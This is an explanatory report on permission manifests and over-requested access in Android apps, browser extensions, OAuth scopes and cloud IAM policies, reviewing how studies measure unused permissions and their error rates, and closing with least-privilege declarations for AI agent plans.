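# Permission manifests and over-requested access in software, and what the record implies for AI plans

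## What is a permission manifest, and when does it ask for too much?

A permission is the right to perform a kind of operation on a kind of resource, such as reading the contacts on a phone or writing to a code repository. A permission manifest is a machine-readable list of the permissions that a program's author believes it needs, and the list is fixed before the program runs. Phones, web browsers, online accounts and cloud platforms use manifests or similar lists. A user or administrator approves some or all of the list, and the system that controls access to the resource refuses any operation that was not approved.

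*A Look at SmartPhone Permission Models* (Au, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) compared six phone operating systems and identified two possible functions of a permission system. It lets the user limit what each app can reach, and it may also tell the user what the app reaches or might reach later. A manifest that lists too much makes the limit looser than it has to be and overstates to the user what the app does. The paper calls this overdeclaration. The more general term is overprivilege, which means holding more permissions than the task needs.

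### Four forms of declared and granted access

Every Android app carries a manifest file, which the developer writes with some help from the development tools. According to Google's *App manifest overview*, an app that sends text messages must include a line like this one:

```xml
<manifest>
    <uses-permission android:name="android.permission.SEND_SMS"/>
</manifest>
```

On Android 5.1 and earlier, users granted permissions when installing an app. Au and colleagues describe this as an all-or-nothing choice, since users had to accept the whole list or go without the app. Since Android 6.0, users can approve or reject some permissions while the app is running, though the developer must still declare every permission in the manifest. Android blocks any attempt by an app to use a protected feature without the matching grant.

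A browser extension, a small program that adds functions to a web browser, has a similar file. For Chrome it might read:

```json
{
  "name": "Reading list",
  "permissions": ["storage", "contextMenus"],
  "optional_permissions": ["topSites"],
  "manifest_version": 3
}
```

Again, the developer writes the list, and the browser enforces it. The user approves the entries under "permissions" by installing the extension, and Chrome shows a warning for some of them. The extension requests the entries under "optional_permissions" later, while it is running. Google's *declare permissions*, the reference page for these keys, also describes host permissions, which are patterns of web addresses on which the extension may act. A pattern can cover a single site or, with wildcards, every site the user visits.

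Connected apps work differently, because the resource sits on somebody else's servers. OAuth 2.0 is the protocol through which a person lets an outside application act on an account without giving it the password. The application's request names one or more scopes, a scope being a named bundle of operations on the account. With invented names, the central part of a request looks like this:

```
client_id = meal-planner
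scope     = calendar.read contacts.read
```

The application's developer chooses the scopes from a set that the service defines. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012), the text of the standard, describes how the application obtains access. The application sends the user's browser to the service's authorization server, which checks who the user is and establishes whether the user agrees. If so, the server returns a short-lived code, which the application exchanges for an access token. The server may ignore part or all of the requested scope, but it must inform the application when the scope it grants differs from the request. At Google, the user can grant some of the requested permissions and withhold others. The service then enforces the granted scopes at each call, so a token for the calendar does not give access to the address book.

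The last form is the cloud IAM policy, a rule in a cloud provider's identity and access management system stating which identity may do what to which resource. The following policy, in the format of Amazon's cloud platform AWS, lets its holder list the contents of one storage bucket:

```json
{
  "Statement": {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::quarterly-reports"
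  }
}
```

An administrator typically writes the policy and attaches it to a user, a group or a role (an identity that people or programs can assume for a time). AWS evaluates the attached policies whenever that identity makes a request. Access is denied by default, according to AWS's *Example IAM identity-based policies*, so an identity with no policy can do nothing. Attaching the policy grants the access, so no separate approver is required, and the program that will run under the policy may never have declared what access it needs. Other rules can still narrow that access. For example, a permissions boundary caps what an identity's own policies can grant, so an auditor who reads one policy in isolation may overestimate the access it gives.

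These systems also differ in granularity, meaning how finely they divide operations and resources. At the time of Au and colleagues' survey, Android offered outside developers 75 permissions and Windows Phone 7 offered 15. If the only available permission covers ten operations, a program that needs one of them must request access to all ten. Counting permissions will not reveal this excess, because the program requested only one permission and uses it.

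### Least privilege, and what excess costs

Engineers judge all four forms by the principle of least privilege, which is older than any of them. In 1975 the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder listed it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* as one of eight design principles for protecting stored information. It says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They compared it to the military rule of need-to-know.

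Saltzer and Schroeder's main argument for least privilege was that it limits the damage from accident or error. If a clean-up script can only list files, the worst a bug can do is produce a wrong list, but the same bug can destroy data if someone has also given the script the right to delete, perhaps because a later version might need it. They added that when somebody has misused a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to audit if fewer programs hold it.

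Excess permissions also let an attacker who takes over a program do more damage, because the attacker can use any permission the program holds. Au and colleagues make this argument about phone apps with exploitable flaws, and Google gives it as a reason Chrome extensions have permissions.

In either case, the surplus permission does no harm by itself, but it would make some other failure more damaging if one occurred. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles served best as warnings that a design needs careful review, and that the review might find the violation unimportant. Figures on overprivilege should be read the same way. They measure exposure, which can be large even if no damage has occurred so far.

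Another of the 1975 principles, fail-safe defaults, helps explain why excess tends to persist. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that systems refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a system usually blocks something legitimate, and people notice quickly. When a system instead allows everything it doesn't forbid, a mistake lets something through and can go unnoticed in normal use. Similarly, a developer who leaves a needed permission out of a manifest (under-declaration) will probably find out in the first test, when a feature breaks, but an app with one permission too many still works perfectly. Au and colleagues observed that users do not generally complain about overdeclaration as they would about a bug. Finding it therefore takes a deliberate search, which requires a definition of what to look for.

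### Declared, granted, used and needed

It helps to treat each permission as a pair, one operation on one resource, as Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, do. Four sets of such pairs matter for any program:

- D, the declared permissions: what the program asks for.
- G, the granted permissions: what the user, administrator or system gives it.
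- U, the used permissions: what an observer sees it exercise.
- N, the needed permissions: what its task requires.

D and G are normally on record, though in different places.

| System | Record of D | Record of G |
|---|---|---|
| Android app | Permission lines in the manifest | The phone's record of what it and the user have allowed |
| Browser extension | Permission keys in the manifest | Install-time approvals plus later ones |
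| Connected app | Scopes in the request | Scopes attached to the token |
| Cloud identity | Often none | Attached policies, less any caps |

The permissions software is granted are usually a subset of those it declares. On early Android, the two sets were the same for any app a user had installed. OAuth allows an exception, because the server may apply a default scope if the application leaves the scope out of its request. The application can then receive access it never declared.

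U takes more work to determine. An investigator can watch the program run for some period or examine its code for calls that would require a permission. Stowaway, an early research tool for Android apps, used the second method to estimate what an app needed. N is the hardest of the four to determine because no file records it. D is only evidence about N because, as Au and colleagues put it, Android showed users what the developer believed the app needed.

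Excess is D minus N, the permissions a program asks for that its task does not require. Because N is so hard to observe, studies usually measure D minus U, the permissions declared but not seen in use. Where there is no declaration, as in most cloud accounts, they start from G, the permissions granted. Substituting U for N is reasonable, but it can overstate or understate the excess. Both errors can occur in a hypothetical example, in which an investigator watches a self-employed plumber's bookkeeping app throughout June.

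| Permission | D | G | U (June) | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read bank transactions | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Write to the ledger | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| File the tax return | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Read contacts | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Read location | yes | no | no | no |

The app files a tax return once a year, in January, so it needs that permission but leaves it unused the rest of the year. An advertising library inside the app copies the plumber's contacts every day, though the app doesn't need them. The true excess, D minus N, is therefore contacts and location, while the measured excess, D minus U, is the tax return and location. Each is two permissions out of five, so a study that reported 40% excess would have the right number but would misidentify one of the two permissions.

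The two measures no longer overlap if the investigator counts only the permissions the plumber granted. Because the plumber refused the location request, the only unused permission is the tax return and the only unneeded one is contacts. An administrator who revoked everything unused would break the app in January without stopping the leak of contacts.

In general the gap between the two measures is

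$$|D \setminus U| - |D \setminus N| = |(D \cap N) \setminus U| - |(D \cap U) \setminus N|$$

The first term on the right counts declared permissions that are needed but idle, and the second counts declared permissions that are used but unneeded. Either can be larger, so D minus U can overstate or understate the real excess. Watching for longer helps only with the idle permissions. After a full year, the investigator would see the tax return go through and add that permission to U. But longer observation would never reveal that the contacts permission was unnecessary, because the software keeps using it.

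Whether the app needs the contacts permission depends on how its task is defined. The plumber wants it for bookkeeping, but the developer may also count earning advertising revenue as part of its purpose, which would make the permission necessary. For least privilege, the plumber's definition seems right because the plumber's address book is at stake, but a log of permission use is not enough to settle the question.

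### AI agents and their plans

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a sequence of actions to complete a task. A tool is an executable program with defined inputs, such as one that searches the web or sends an e-mail. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces how an agent handles a request to record next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The model outputs a tool call. The agent's runtime, the ordinary software around the model, executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then chooses another call, and this repeats until the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

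A plan is the sequence of actions that the agent intends to take. Before the first call, the agent or software working on its behalf declares the plan's access by listing the permissions the plan requires. For the weather request, these might be permissions to read the forecast service, read the user's stored location, and write to one spreadsheet. The user or a policy approves the list, and the runtime refuses any call outside it. The list is like a phone app's permission manifest, except that the agent or its software writes it for one task and one user, while a developer writes one manifest for everything the app will ever do on anyone's phone.

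*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes a case for declaring permissions per task. Enterprises have long given people access by job role, because no one could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can compute a permission set when somebody assigns the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly restates least privilege for agents as the minimum necessary for the current task and context. It adds that the scope should adjust as the task evolves, which is somewhat at odds with a list fixed in advance. Pirch and colleagues identify a related difficulty with agent skills, which are add-on packages that describe how to reach a goal. The model still chooses the tools at runtime, so the same skill can lead to different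 calls each time.

Plans also complicate the meaning of N. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) uses A(π) for the permissions that a plan π requires and notes that these depend on how the agent chooses to do the job. Suppose a manager asks for last month's sales total. One plan reads a finished summary table, and another downloads every customer record and adds up the orders. The second plan could declare exactly the access it needs and still take far more than the manager's question requires. Access can therefore be excessive because the declaration goes beyond what the plan needs or because the plan needs more than the task does.

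Many agents currently run without such a declaration, using access that somebody granted earlier for general use. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the code-hosting service, through a token with a broad repository scope. The token gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, for every repository the user can access. Summarizing one project's open issues takes only two read-only tools confined to that project. The user could issue a narrower token, but the next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve a different repository.

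## How are unused permissions found in Android apps, and how often is the finding wrong?

To find the permissions that an Android app declares but does not use, an investigator compares its manifest with an estimate of what its code can do. The manifest is easy to read, but the estimate requires knowing which permissions each method in Android's programming interface (API) needs. Apps use the API to reach the camera, the contacts and the rest of the phone, and it has thousands of methods. Google's documentation for Android 2.2 listed the required permissions for only 78 of them.

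Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, worked out the rest by experiment and built a tool, Stowaway, on the results.

### How Stowaway works

The researchers began with a permission map, a table linking each API call to the permissions it requires. They altered a copy of Android 2.2 to log every permission check, then called the API's methods and read the log. Most of the calls came from Randoop, an automatic test generator. It tries sequences of methods, keeps those that run without an error, and uses their results as inputs to further calls. Randoop reached 60% of the 16,732 methods. It failed where a method needed a particular argument or had to follow another method in a set order, so the team wrote a second generator whose tests a person could edit. That raised coverage to 85%. They checked the entries by running the tests with and without the permissions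 in question. The map listed 1,259 calls that check for a permission. Google's documentation gave permission requirements for 78 methods, and the map contradicted it on 6 of them.

Next, Stowaway turns an app's compiled code back into readable instructions and lists the API calls. It also searches for addresses of Android's built-in databases, such as the contacts, and for certain messages between apps and the system. It uses rules of thumb for a few permissions, because the core of the operating system enforces them and the checks never appear in the log. For instance, it counts an app as needing permission to write to the phone's memory card if the text "sdcard" appears in the app's code or layout files.

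Stowaway then looks up every call in the map, collects the permissions, and subtracts them from the manifest. If C is the set of calls found in the app, M(c) the permissions that the map lists for call c, and D the declared permissions, the reported excess E is

$$E = D \setminus S, \qquad S = \bigcup_{c \in C} M(c)$$

Here S is the static estimate of use, made without running the app. Mistakes can make E too large or too small. If the tool misses a call or the map lacks an entry, S may be too small, and a permission the app uses appears in E as a false alarm. S may be too large if the tool counts a call that never runs or the map lists a permission the call doesn't require, and then a needless permission is missed.

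### One-third of apps, and a check on forty

Felt and colleagues downloaded their apps in October 2010, nearly all of them from the lists of most popular free and paid apps. After setting a few aside to test their tool, Stowaway, they had 940. They examined 40 by hand and ran Stowaway automatically on the other 900, flagging 323 (36%) for unused permissions. The tool could account for every API call in 795 of the 900, and it flagged 32.7% of those. Among the flagged apps in this smaller group, 56% had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer.

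To measure Stowaway's error rate, the researchers checked its warnings for 40 apps by hand. It had flagged 18 of the apps, with 42 unnecessary permissions between them. The researchers read the code of all 18 and ran the ones that still worked on their logging version of Android. They judged 39 of the 42 warnings correct, so 7% were false alarms. All three false alarms came from gaps in Stowaway's map of which operations need which permissions. Two apps ran protected commands through the phone's command line, and one displayed a web page that asked for the user's location.

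The 7% false-alarm rate is based on only three errors in 42 warnings. Even if the warnings were independent of one another, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Felt and colleagues used the 7% to lower their estimate of the share of apps with unused permissions from 32.7% to 30.4%. That rate applies to permissions rather than apps, but correcting by app gives a similar result. Only one of the 18 flagged apps had no unused permissions, which would lower the estimate to about 31%.

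A larger gap is that the review covered only the apps Stowaway had flagged. Nobody searched the other 22 for needless permissions the tool had missed, and Felt and colleagues say they did not measure this kind of error. Readers can therefore use the 7% to judge how far to trust a warning, but not how far to trust a clean result.

### Larger maps and more exact ones

Stowaway's map took considerable manual work and covered one version of Android. In *PScout*, Au, Zhou and colleagues (2012) derived a map from Android's source code instead. Their program, PScout, finds each place where Android checks for a permission and traces the chain of calls back to every method an app could use to reach it. Because the process is nearly automatic, they could repeat it for four versions of Android. For Android 2.2, it produced 17,218 mappings between calls and permissions, compared with Stowaway's 1,259.

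Au and colleagues tried both maps on the same 1,260 apps, using the same list of calls for each app. Stowaway's map flagged 564 apps as declaring too many permissions, and PScout's much larger map flagged 543. The larger map removed few false alarms because most of its 17,218 added entries concern undocumented methods, which ordinary apps seldom call. Only 467 concern documented ones. A map's accuracy therefore depends much more on whether it covers the calls apps actually make than on how many entries it has, and Stowaway's map already covered those calls fairly well.

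Tracing through source code also finds paths that no real call could take. Au and colleagues concluded that up to 20 (7%) of the 292 mappings used by the 1,260 apps might be wrong. Such an error makes a permission look necessary when it isn't, so the unneeded permission goes undetected.

Axplorer, a later static tool, handled the methods through which apps enter the system, and the messages between Android's own components, more carefully. *Bringing Balance to the Force* (Dawoud and Bugiel, 2021) lists Axplorer's message handling as one of its improvements on PScout. But Axplorer still treated every permission a method might check as one the method always requires.

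*Precise Android API Protection Mapping Derivation and Reasoning* (Aafer, Tao and colleagues, 2018) showed that the permissions a method needs can depend on what the app uses it for. For example, apps call the method `listen` to be told about changes in the phone's state. An app that wants to know only when the phone moves to another cell needs permission for approximate location, while an app that follows the data connection needs either of two phone-state permissions. Axplorer's map lists the same four permissions for every call to `listen`, so an app could declare all four, need only one, and still pass a check based on that map.

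Their own tool, Arcade, records both the permissions and the conditions, as a logical formula for each method. In Google's standard versions of Android, about 41% of the protected methods had conditions. Aafer and colleagues examined 12,043 apps that phone makers had preinstalled. Overprivileged apps had an average of 8.3 unneeded permissions according to Arcade's map and 5.7 according to Axplorer's. The team checked 120 apps by hand and found the flagged permissions unneeded in 112. They could not tell in the other 8, because the answer depended on values that the code did not reveal. So on these apps, the simpler map missed many unneeded permissions, and the more exact map's extra findings do not seem to be false alarms.

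### How a gap in the map becomes a false alarm

Arcade had a blind spot of its own, which it shared with Axplorer. Both tools read the part of Android written in Java. Another part, the native libraries, consists of C and C++ code that deals with hardware such as the camera and sensors, and some permission checks take place there. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *NatiDroid*, traced one case from beginning to end in a popular photography app:

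1. The app declares the camera permission and calls `openCamera`, a Java method.
2. `openCamera` passes the request to Android's camera service, which is written in C++.
3. The camera service checks whether the app has the camera permission, and refuses the request if it doesn't.
4. A mapping tool that reads only Java comes to the end of the Java code without meeting a check, so its map has no permission for `openCamera`.
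5. An investigator who uses that map subtracts nothing for the call, finds the camera permission left over, and reports a photography app for asking to use the camera.

Li and colleagues built NatiDroid, a tool that follows calls across the boundary between the two languages. For Android 7.0, it found 449 mappings that Axplorer and Arcade had both missed. The team then applied the maps to more than 11,000 apps. In the worst case, about 71% of the apps that the older maps flagged as overprivileged had at least one false alarm.

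That figure can't be compared directly with Stowaway's 7%, because Stowaway's is a share of permissions and NatiDroid's is a share of apps. An app with one false alarm may also have other permissions that it doesn't need. The researchers also describe the 71% as an upper extreme. Still, it shows that a map can be sophisticated in one respect and wrong about something as ordinary as taking a photograph. Au and colleagues had met the same problem in 2012, when they knew of four permissions that Android checked in native code and added them to PScout's map by hand.

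Dawoud and Bugiel tested Arcade's map with a different kind of tool. Dynamo calls Android's methods while the system is running and observes the checks, much as Felt and colleagues had done ten years earlier. For 951 methods in both maps, Dynamo confirmed 76.1% of Arcade's entries and found 3.1% incorrect and 10.6% incomplete. It also produced entries for 343 methods absent from Arcade's map, but missed 247 that Arcade had. After seeing these results, Aafer's team upgraded Arcade and issued a new map.

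Dawoud and Bugiel point out that no authoritative list exists for checking these maps. Researchers can only compare one map with another and investigate the differences by hand, so they may miss an error that both maps share. Errors can also spread when studies reuse a map. The University of Toronto counted more than 60,000 downloads of PScout's mappings, and any study that relied on them inherited their gaps.

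### Errors in reading the app

Even with a perfect map, a tool still has to find the app's calls. The greatest difficulty for Stowaway was reflection, a Java feature that lets a program pick a method by name while it runs. The name may not appear anywhere in the code, since the program can assemble it from pieces or read it from a phone setting. Of the 900 apps that Felt and colleagues analysed automatically, 545 used reflection to make API calls. Using Stowaway and some manual work, they accounted for these calls in all but 105 apps.

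Those 105 had a much higher rate of warnings.

| Use of reflection | Apps | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 355 | 31% |
| Some, all of it resolved | 440 | 34% |
| Some, not all of it resolved | 105 | 53% |

Part of the jump probably comes from false alarms, because a call that the tool cannot identify adds nothing to S. Developers who use reflection in complicated ways may also make more mistakes in their manifests. Felt and colleagues suspected both causes, and when they reviewed more of these apps, they found several false warnings caused by reflection. They were right to exclude the group from their headline figure.

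Other features of an app's code mislead static analysis too, though not all in the same direction.

| Feature | Why a static tool goes wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Native code inside the app | It can open files and network connections directly, out of sight of a tool that reads only Java code | False alarms |
| Code that the app downloads or generates while running | It is absent from the package that the tool examines | False alarms |
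| Dead code, which no sequence of events can reach | The tool counts its calls as use | Missed excess |
| Library features that the app includes but never calls | The tool counts these calls as well | Missed excess |
| Database addresses | Stowaway cannot tell reading from writing, so it allows the app both permissions | Missed excess |

Libraries that make calls by reflection can also cause false alarms, so Felt and colleagues examined 21 popular libraries by hand. Reading the code won't reveal that a permission is needless if a library actually uses it, as in the plumber's bookkeeping app.

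Dynamic analysis, or observing the app as it runs, avoids most of these difficulties. A log of permission checks will capture a call whether it came through reflection, native code or code the app had just downloaded, provided that the log covers the part of Android that makes the check. Dead code never runs, so it isn't mistaken for use. But if the test misses a feature, any permission that only that feature uses will look unnecessary.

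Au and colleagues built an automatic tester that recognised common screens, filled in login forms and pressed buttons. For half the apps, it reached more than 70% of the on-screen elements and more than 70% of the API calls they found in the code. It had trouble with features that depended on GPS, text messages or incoming network data, so location and messaging permissions were especially likely to go untested.

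For the apps with apparent excess, they also replaced the developer's list of permissions with PScout's shorter one and ran the tester again. No app produced a permission error. This is better evidence than a log of unused permissions because it directly tests whether the app can do without them, but like the log, it can miss a permission needed by a feature the tester didn't reach.

### The same app, two verdicts

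If a static tool finds every call and its map is complete, the two methods put limits on the answer from opposite sides. Let R be the permissions that an app could exercise in at least one possible run, and W the permissions that somebody has watched it exercise. Everything in W is in R, and everything in R is in the static estimate S. So

$$D \setminus S \;\subseteq\; D \setminus R \;\subseteq\; D \setminus W$$

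Static analysis then reports too little excess, if it errs at all, and dynamic analysis reports too much.

Geneiatakis, Nai Fovino and colleagues (2015), in *A Permission verification approach for android mobile applications*, applied both methods to 265 apps. They took each app apart, listed the API calls in its code, and inserted a line before each call to record when it ran. Then they reassembled the app and used Android's standard test program to send it 1,500 random touches and other events.

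One of the apps, Accessories(3), declares three permissions. Its code contains calls that require all three, so static analysis found no excess permissions. The app used only one during the test, so dynamic analysis reported the other two, checking the network state and making the phone vibrate, as unused.

| Method | Permissions apparently in use | Reported excess |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 3 of 3 | None |
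| Dynamic | 1 of 3 | Network state, vibration |

By the inequality above, the app has from zero to two permissions that it can never exercise. The static result seems more believable, because an average test run executed only 11 of the 718 methods in the app's code. An app might well vibrate only when an alarm goes off, for example, and random tapping would be unlikely to set one. Geneiatakis and colleagues give the app an exposure probability of 0.66, but this is just the two unexercised permissions divided by the three declared. A less thorough test would have raised the number without any change in the app.

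The verdicts were reversed for Hello, a small app the researchers had written themselves, which saves a greeting to the memory card. They knew it needed permission to write there, and their own test confirmed this, but Stowaway's online version reported the permission as unnecessary. They blamed the error on Stowaway not checking which code actually runs. That explanation is hard to accept, because skipping this check should make a tool count too many calls, and here it counted too few. Hello even uses a call that, according to Felt and colleagues, Stowaway treats as a sign that an app needs this permission. More likely, that rule of thumb failed for a reason neither team identified. Whatever the cause, S was too small, so the limits no longer held.

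Static tools can also disagree with each other even when they use the same permission map, so their results evidently depend on more than the map. Geneiatakis and colleagues used the map that Felt and colleagues published, but their analysis flagged four permissions in a shopping app, including permission to send text messages, while Stowaway flagged none.

### How far the old figures hold

The published shares of overprivileged apps range widely, and much of the spread comes from the choice of apps and maps.

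| Study | Apps | Map | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt and colleagues | 795 popular apps from 2010 | Stowaway, Android 2.2 | 33% |
| Au and colleagues | 1,260 apps from Google's store | PScout, Android 2.2 | 43% |
| Geneiatakis and colleagues | 265 leading apps from Google's store | Stowaway's Android 2.2 map, with the apps on Android 4.2.2 | 87% |
| Aafer and colleagues | 12,043 preinstalled apps | Arcade, Android 6.0 to 7.1 | 61.5% |

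The 87% figure deserves the least weight. Au and colleagues counted 467 mappings for documented methods in Android 2.2 and 723 in Android 4.0, and some existing methods began to require a permission between those versions. An app written for the newer system could therefore call a method that the version 2.2 map didn't cover and look overprivileged. Geneiatakis and colleagues assign a static warning a probability of 1, although they acknowledge elsewhere that an incomplete map would produce false alarms. They also say that 265 apps are too few to establish a general trend.

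Stowaway's figure of one-third is more reliable. A hand check supports it, and replacing its permission map with PScout's very different one changed the number of flagged apps by only about 4%. That swap tests only the map, though. Both counts used the same list of calls from each app, so both missed any calls hidden by reflection, and Au and colleagues warned against reading their totals as absolute measures. The safest reading is that roughly three in ten popular apps in late 2010 declared at least one permission that their code could not use, and that an unknown number of other cases were missed. Under both maps, most of these apps exceeded their needs by only one or two permissions, but Aafer and colleagues found much larger excesses in preinstalled apps.

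None of this supports a percentage for apps on phones today. The old figures can't be corrected either, because missing native checks in the maps inflate the count of unused permissions, while ignored conditions lower it. A current figure would require a map of today's Android that includes both the native checks and the conditions, along with a hand check that includes some of the apps the tool had passed. The figure would also mean something different now. In 2010, installing an app gave it every permission in its manifest that Android offered to outside developers, needed or not. Android silently refused permissions reserved for apps that were preinstalled or signed by the phone's maker, and Felt and colleagues found that 9% of overprivileged apps had requested one of these without needing it. Users now approve some permissions while an app is running, so an app that never uses such a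 permission may never ask for it, and so never hold it.

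## How much access do browser extensions request and use?

Researchers can use browser extensions to study what difference a manifest makes, but not Android apps, which have had manifests from the beginning. Firefox used to give every extension the full privileges of the user running the browser. When Google launched Chrome extensions in 2009, it required developers to declare in advance what access their extensions would have. Extension manifests also list the websites on which the extension may act, and much of the exposure comes from that list.

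### What the manifest contains

In the current format, Manifest V3, a hypothetical price-comparison extension might have this manifest:

```json
{
  "name": "Price checker",
  "version": "1.0",
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "permissions": ["storage", "scripting", "activeTab"],
  "host_permissions": ["https://shop.example/*"],
  "optional_permissions": ["bookmarks"],
  "optional_host_permissions": ["*://*/*"]
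}
```

The entries under "permissions" name parts of the browser's programming interface. The "storage" entry lets an extension save its own settings, and "scripting" lets it run code inside web pages, but only those it also has access to.

That access usually comes from host permissions. Here the extension may read and change every page on one shop's site, including anything the user types there. If the developer had written `*://*/*` or `<all_urls>` instead, it could also read and change pages on the user's webmail and bank sites. *impact of extension privileges* (2022), an article from a series on extension security, calls host permissions "the crown jewels" and says readers will probably find an all-site pattern in their favourite extension's manifest.

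The "activeTab" entry is a narrower alternative that gives an extension no access to any page until the user invokes the extension, for instance by clicking its toolbar button. The extension can then read and change the page in the current tab until the user moves to another site or closes the tab. A price checker that works only on demand could use "activeTab" instead of host permissions, but an ad blocker couldn't, because it has to act before anyone clicks.

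Optional entries limit what the extension may request later. A developer's bug report to WebKit (2025), the project behind Safari's browser engine, describes an extreme case: a manifest with an empty "permissions" list and every website under "optional_host_permissions". The developer expected the extension's icon to stay grey because the extension had not yet requested anything. Safari instead showed a warning and asked the user to allow access to an advertising company's domain. Counting optional entries as access already granted would be a similar mistake.

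An extension can also have site access that isn't listed in its host permission keys. A developer can list scripts for the browser to insert automatically into pages whose addresses match certain patterns. Each script has its own patterns, so an audit has to include those patterns too.

Some interface permissions apply only to the sites that the extension can reach. For example, "cookies" covers the small pieces of data that sites use to recognise a logged-in user, and "webRequest" covers the browser's network traffic. If J is the set of such permissions in a manifest and H the set of sites, the extension gets every combination:

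$$J \times H$$

Suppose an extension needs cookies from one site and network traffic from another. The manifest format can't limit each permission to its own site, so the extension gets both permissions on both sites, which makes four permission-and-site pairs when it needs only two. With an all-site pattern, each of these permissions covers the whole web. A tool that only checks whether the code uses each manifest entry would miss the excess, because the extension uses both permissions and both sites.

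### Firefox without declarations, Chrome with them

*Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth et al., 2010) examined 25 popular Firefox extensions. All of them could read and write any of the user's files and start other programs, so a malicious website that exploited a bug in one could do the same. Firefox extensions did not declare what access they needed, so the researchers judged each one's needs from what it did. They concluded that 22 of the 25 (88%) needed less than full privileges.

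Barth and colleagues also found that 76% of the extensions they studied used interfaces more powerful than necessary. A manifest alone would not have helped much with these extensions, because it can't divide access more finely than the browser's interfaces do. They therefore proposed a new extension system rather than a list of permissions for the old one. The new system combined least privilege with barriers between web pages and the different parts of an extension, and Chrome adopted it.

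*The Effectiveness of Application Permissions* (Felt, Greenwood and Wagner, 2011) examined 1,000 Chrome extensions and classed 14.7% as overprivileged. This figure isn't comparable with the 88% for Firefox, so the two don't show how much manifests reduced the problem. The Firefox figure compares full power with what each extension's function required, while the Chrome figure comes from static analysis of declared permissions. An extension that uses everything it declares may still have more access than its function requires.

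A fairer comparison is the share of extensions that had full power. On Firefox, every extension did. On Chrome, only the 1.4% that included binary plugins were free of the browser's restrictions, according to *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012). Extensions with these plugins, which are compiled programs, had to pass a manual security review before appearing in Chrome's store. By this measure, Chrome removed the most dangerous access from nearly all extensions, although this was partly due to the narrower interfaces.

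Carlini and colleagues also tested whether declarations limit the damage when an extension has a security flaw. They took 50 popular and 50 randomly chosen Chrome extensions from June 2011, leaving out any with binary plugins. They ran each one, watched its network traffic, read its code and built working attacks. They found 27 extensions with flaws that would give an attacker control of the core, the part that holds the extension's permissions. They rated each extension by the worst access an attacker would gain.

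| Severity | What the attacker would gain | Extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The ability to run any program on the user's computer | 0 |
| High | The content of all websites | 12 |
| Medium | Private data such as browsing history, or the content of sensitive sites | 8 |
| Low | The content of other specific sites, or the ability to annoy the user | 3 |
| None | No permissions | 4 |

Without a permission system, all 27 extensions would have been rated critical. None were, but that is less impressive than it looks because only extensions with binary plugins could have reached that level, and the researchers had excluded them. The more useful result is that 15 fell below high severity. Twelve were rated high, and the same number had declared access to all sites. For extensions with access to all sites, the manifest still kept an attacker away from the user's files but did not protect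 the user's web accounts.

The researchers found no support for their expectation that developers who wrote insecure code would also be careless with permissions. The 27 vulnerable extensions requested permissions at a slightly lower rate than the other 73, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Declared permissions also limit what an attacker can do after taking over an extension through a supply-chain compromise, as *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) points out.

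### Permissions the code never uses

*A Security Analysis of Browser Extensions* (2014) compared the permissions a set of Chrome extensions requested with those they used. The researchers read the permissions from each manifest, then searched the extension's background scripts, the code that runs independently of any page, for calls that required them. Almost half the extensions requested more than they used. Most of these had one or two extra permissions, but 192 had four or more, and the extras included access to cookies.

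The researchers assumed that only background scripts could call the protected interfaces. In Chrome's design, as Carlini and colleagues describe it, the core also includes an extension's options page and other parts of its user interface. A permission that only the options page used would therefore look unnecessary, which could make the count too high. The count could also be too low, because the researchers left out extra permissions that they thought nobody could abuse.

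A much larger comparison covers 136,018 Chrome extensions as of December 2019. It includes all their script and page files, which avoids the problem with options pages. About 59% declared at least one permission with no matching call in their code. Of the 18,991 extensions that declared "cookies", 12,174 had no code that used it. Almost 10% of all the extensions contained calls for which they had not declared the permission. Some of those calls would fail, but others could work, because a script inserted into a page can sometimes use a permission that the user gave to the website, such as access to location.

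The shares of 14.7%, almost half and 59% do not establish a trend, because the samples and methods differ. The 2019 figure may also be too high. The analysis could not follow heavily disguised code or code that an extension generated while running, so permissions used only in such code would look unused, as happens with reflection in Android apps. About a quarter of the extensions had settings that could allow them to generate code while running.

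More importantly for the user, the 2019 comparison did not test host permissions. It passed any extension that declared only address patterns, even if a pattern covered every website. Searching for interface calls can't show which sites an extension needs. A password manager and a tool for one online shop may call the same function to read a page, but only the password manager has a good reason to call it on every site.

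### Requests in 2022 and 2024

Recent large studies count the access that extensions request but don't check whether they use it. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) draws on a March 2024 crawl of the Chrome and Firefox stores, which yielded 119,152 Chrome manifests and 37,631 Firefox manifests. The researchers searched these manifests for three interfaces that can expose cookies.

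Across both stores, 7,882 extensions, or 5%, used the cookies interface, and 54.8% of these could reach every cookie in the browser. Of the extensions with "webRequest", 65.2% could read and modify any network request. Developers who requested either of these sensitive permissions usually combined it with access to all sites. It is not possible to tell from the manifests how many extensions needed such broad access. A general cookie manager does need every cookie, and an ad blocker has to work across the web.

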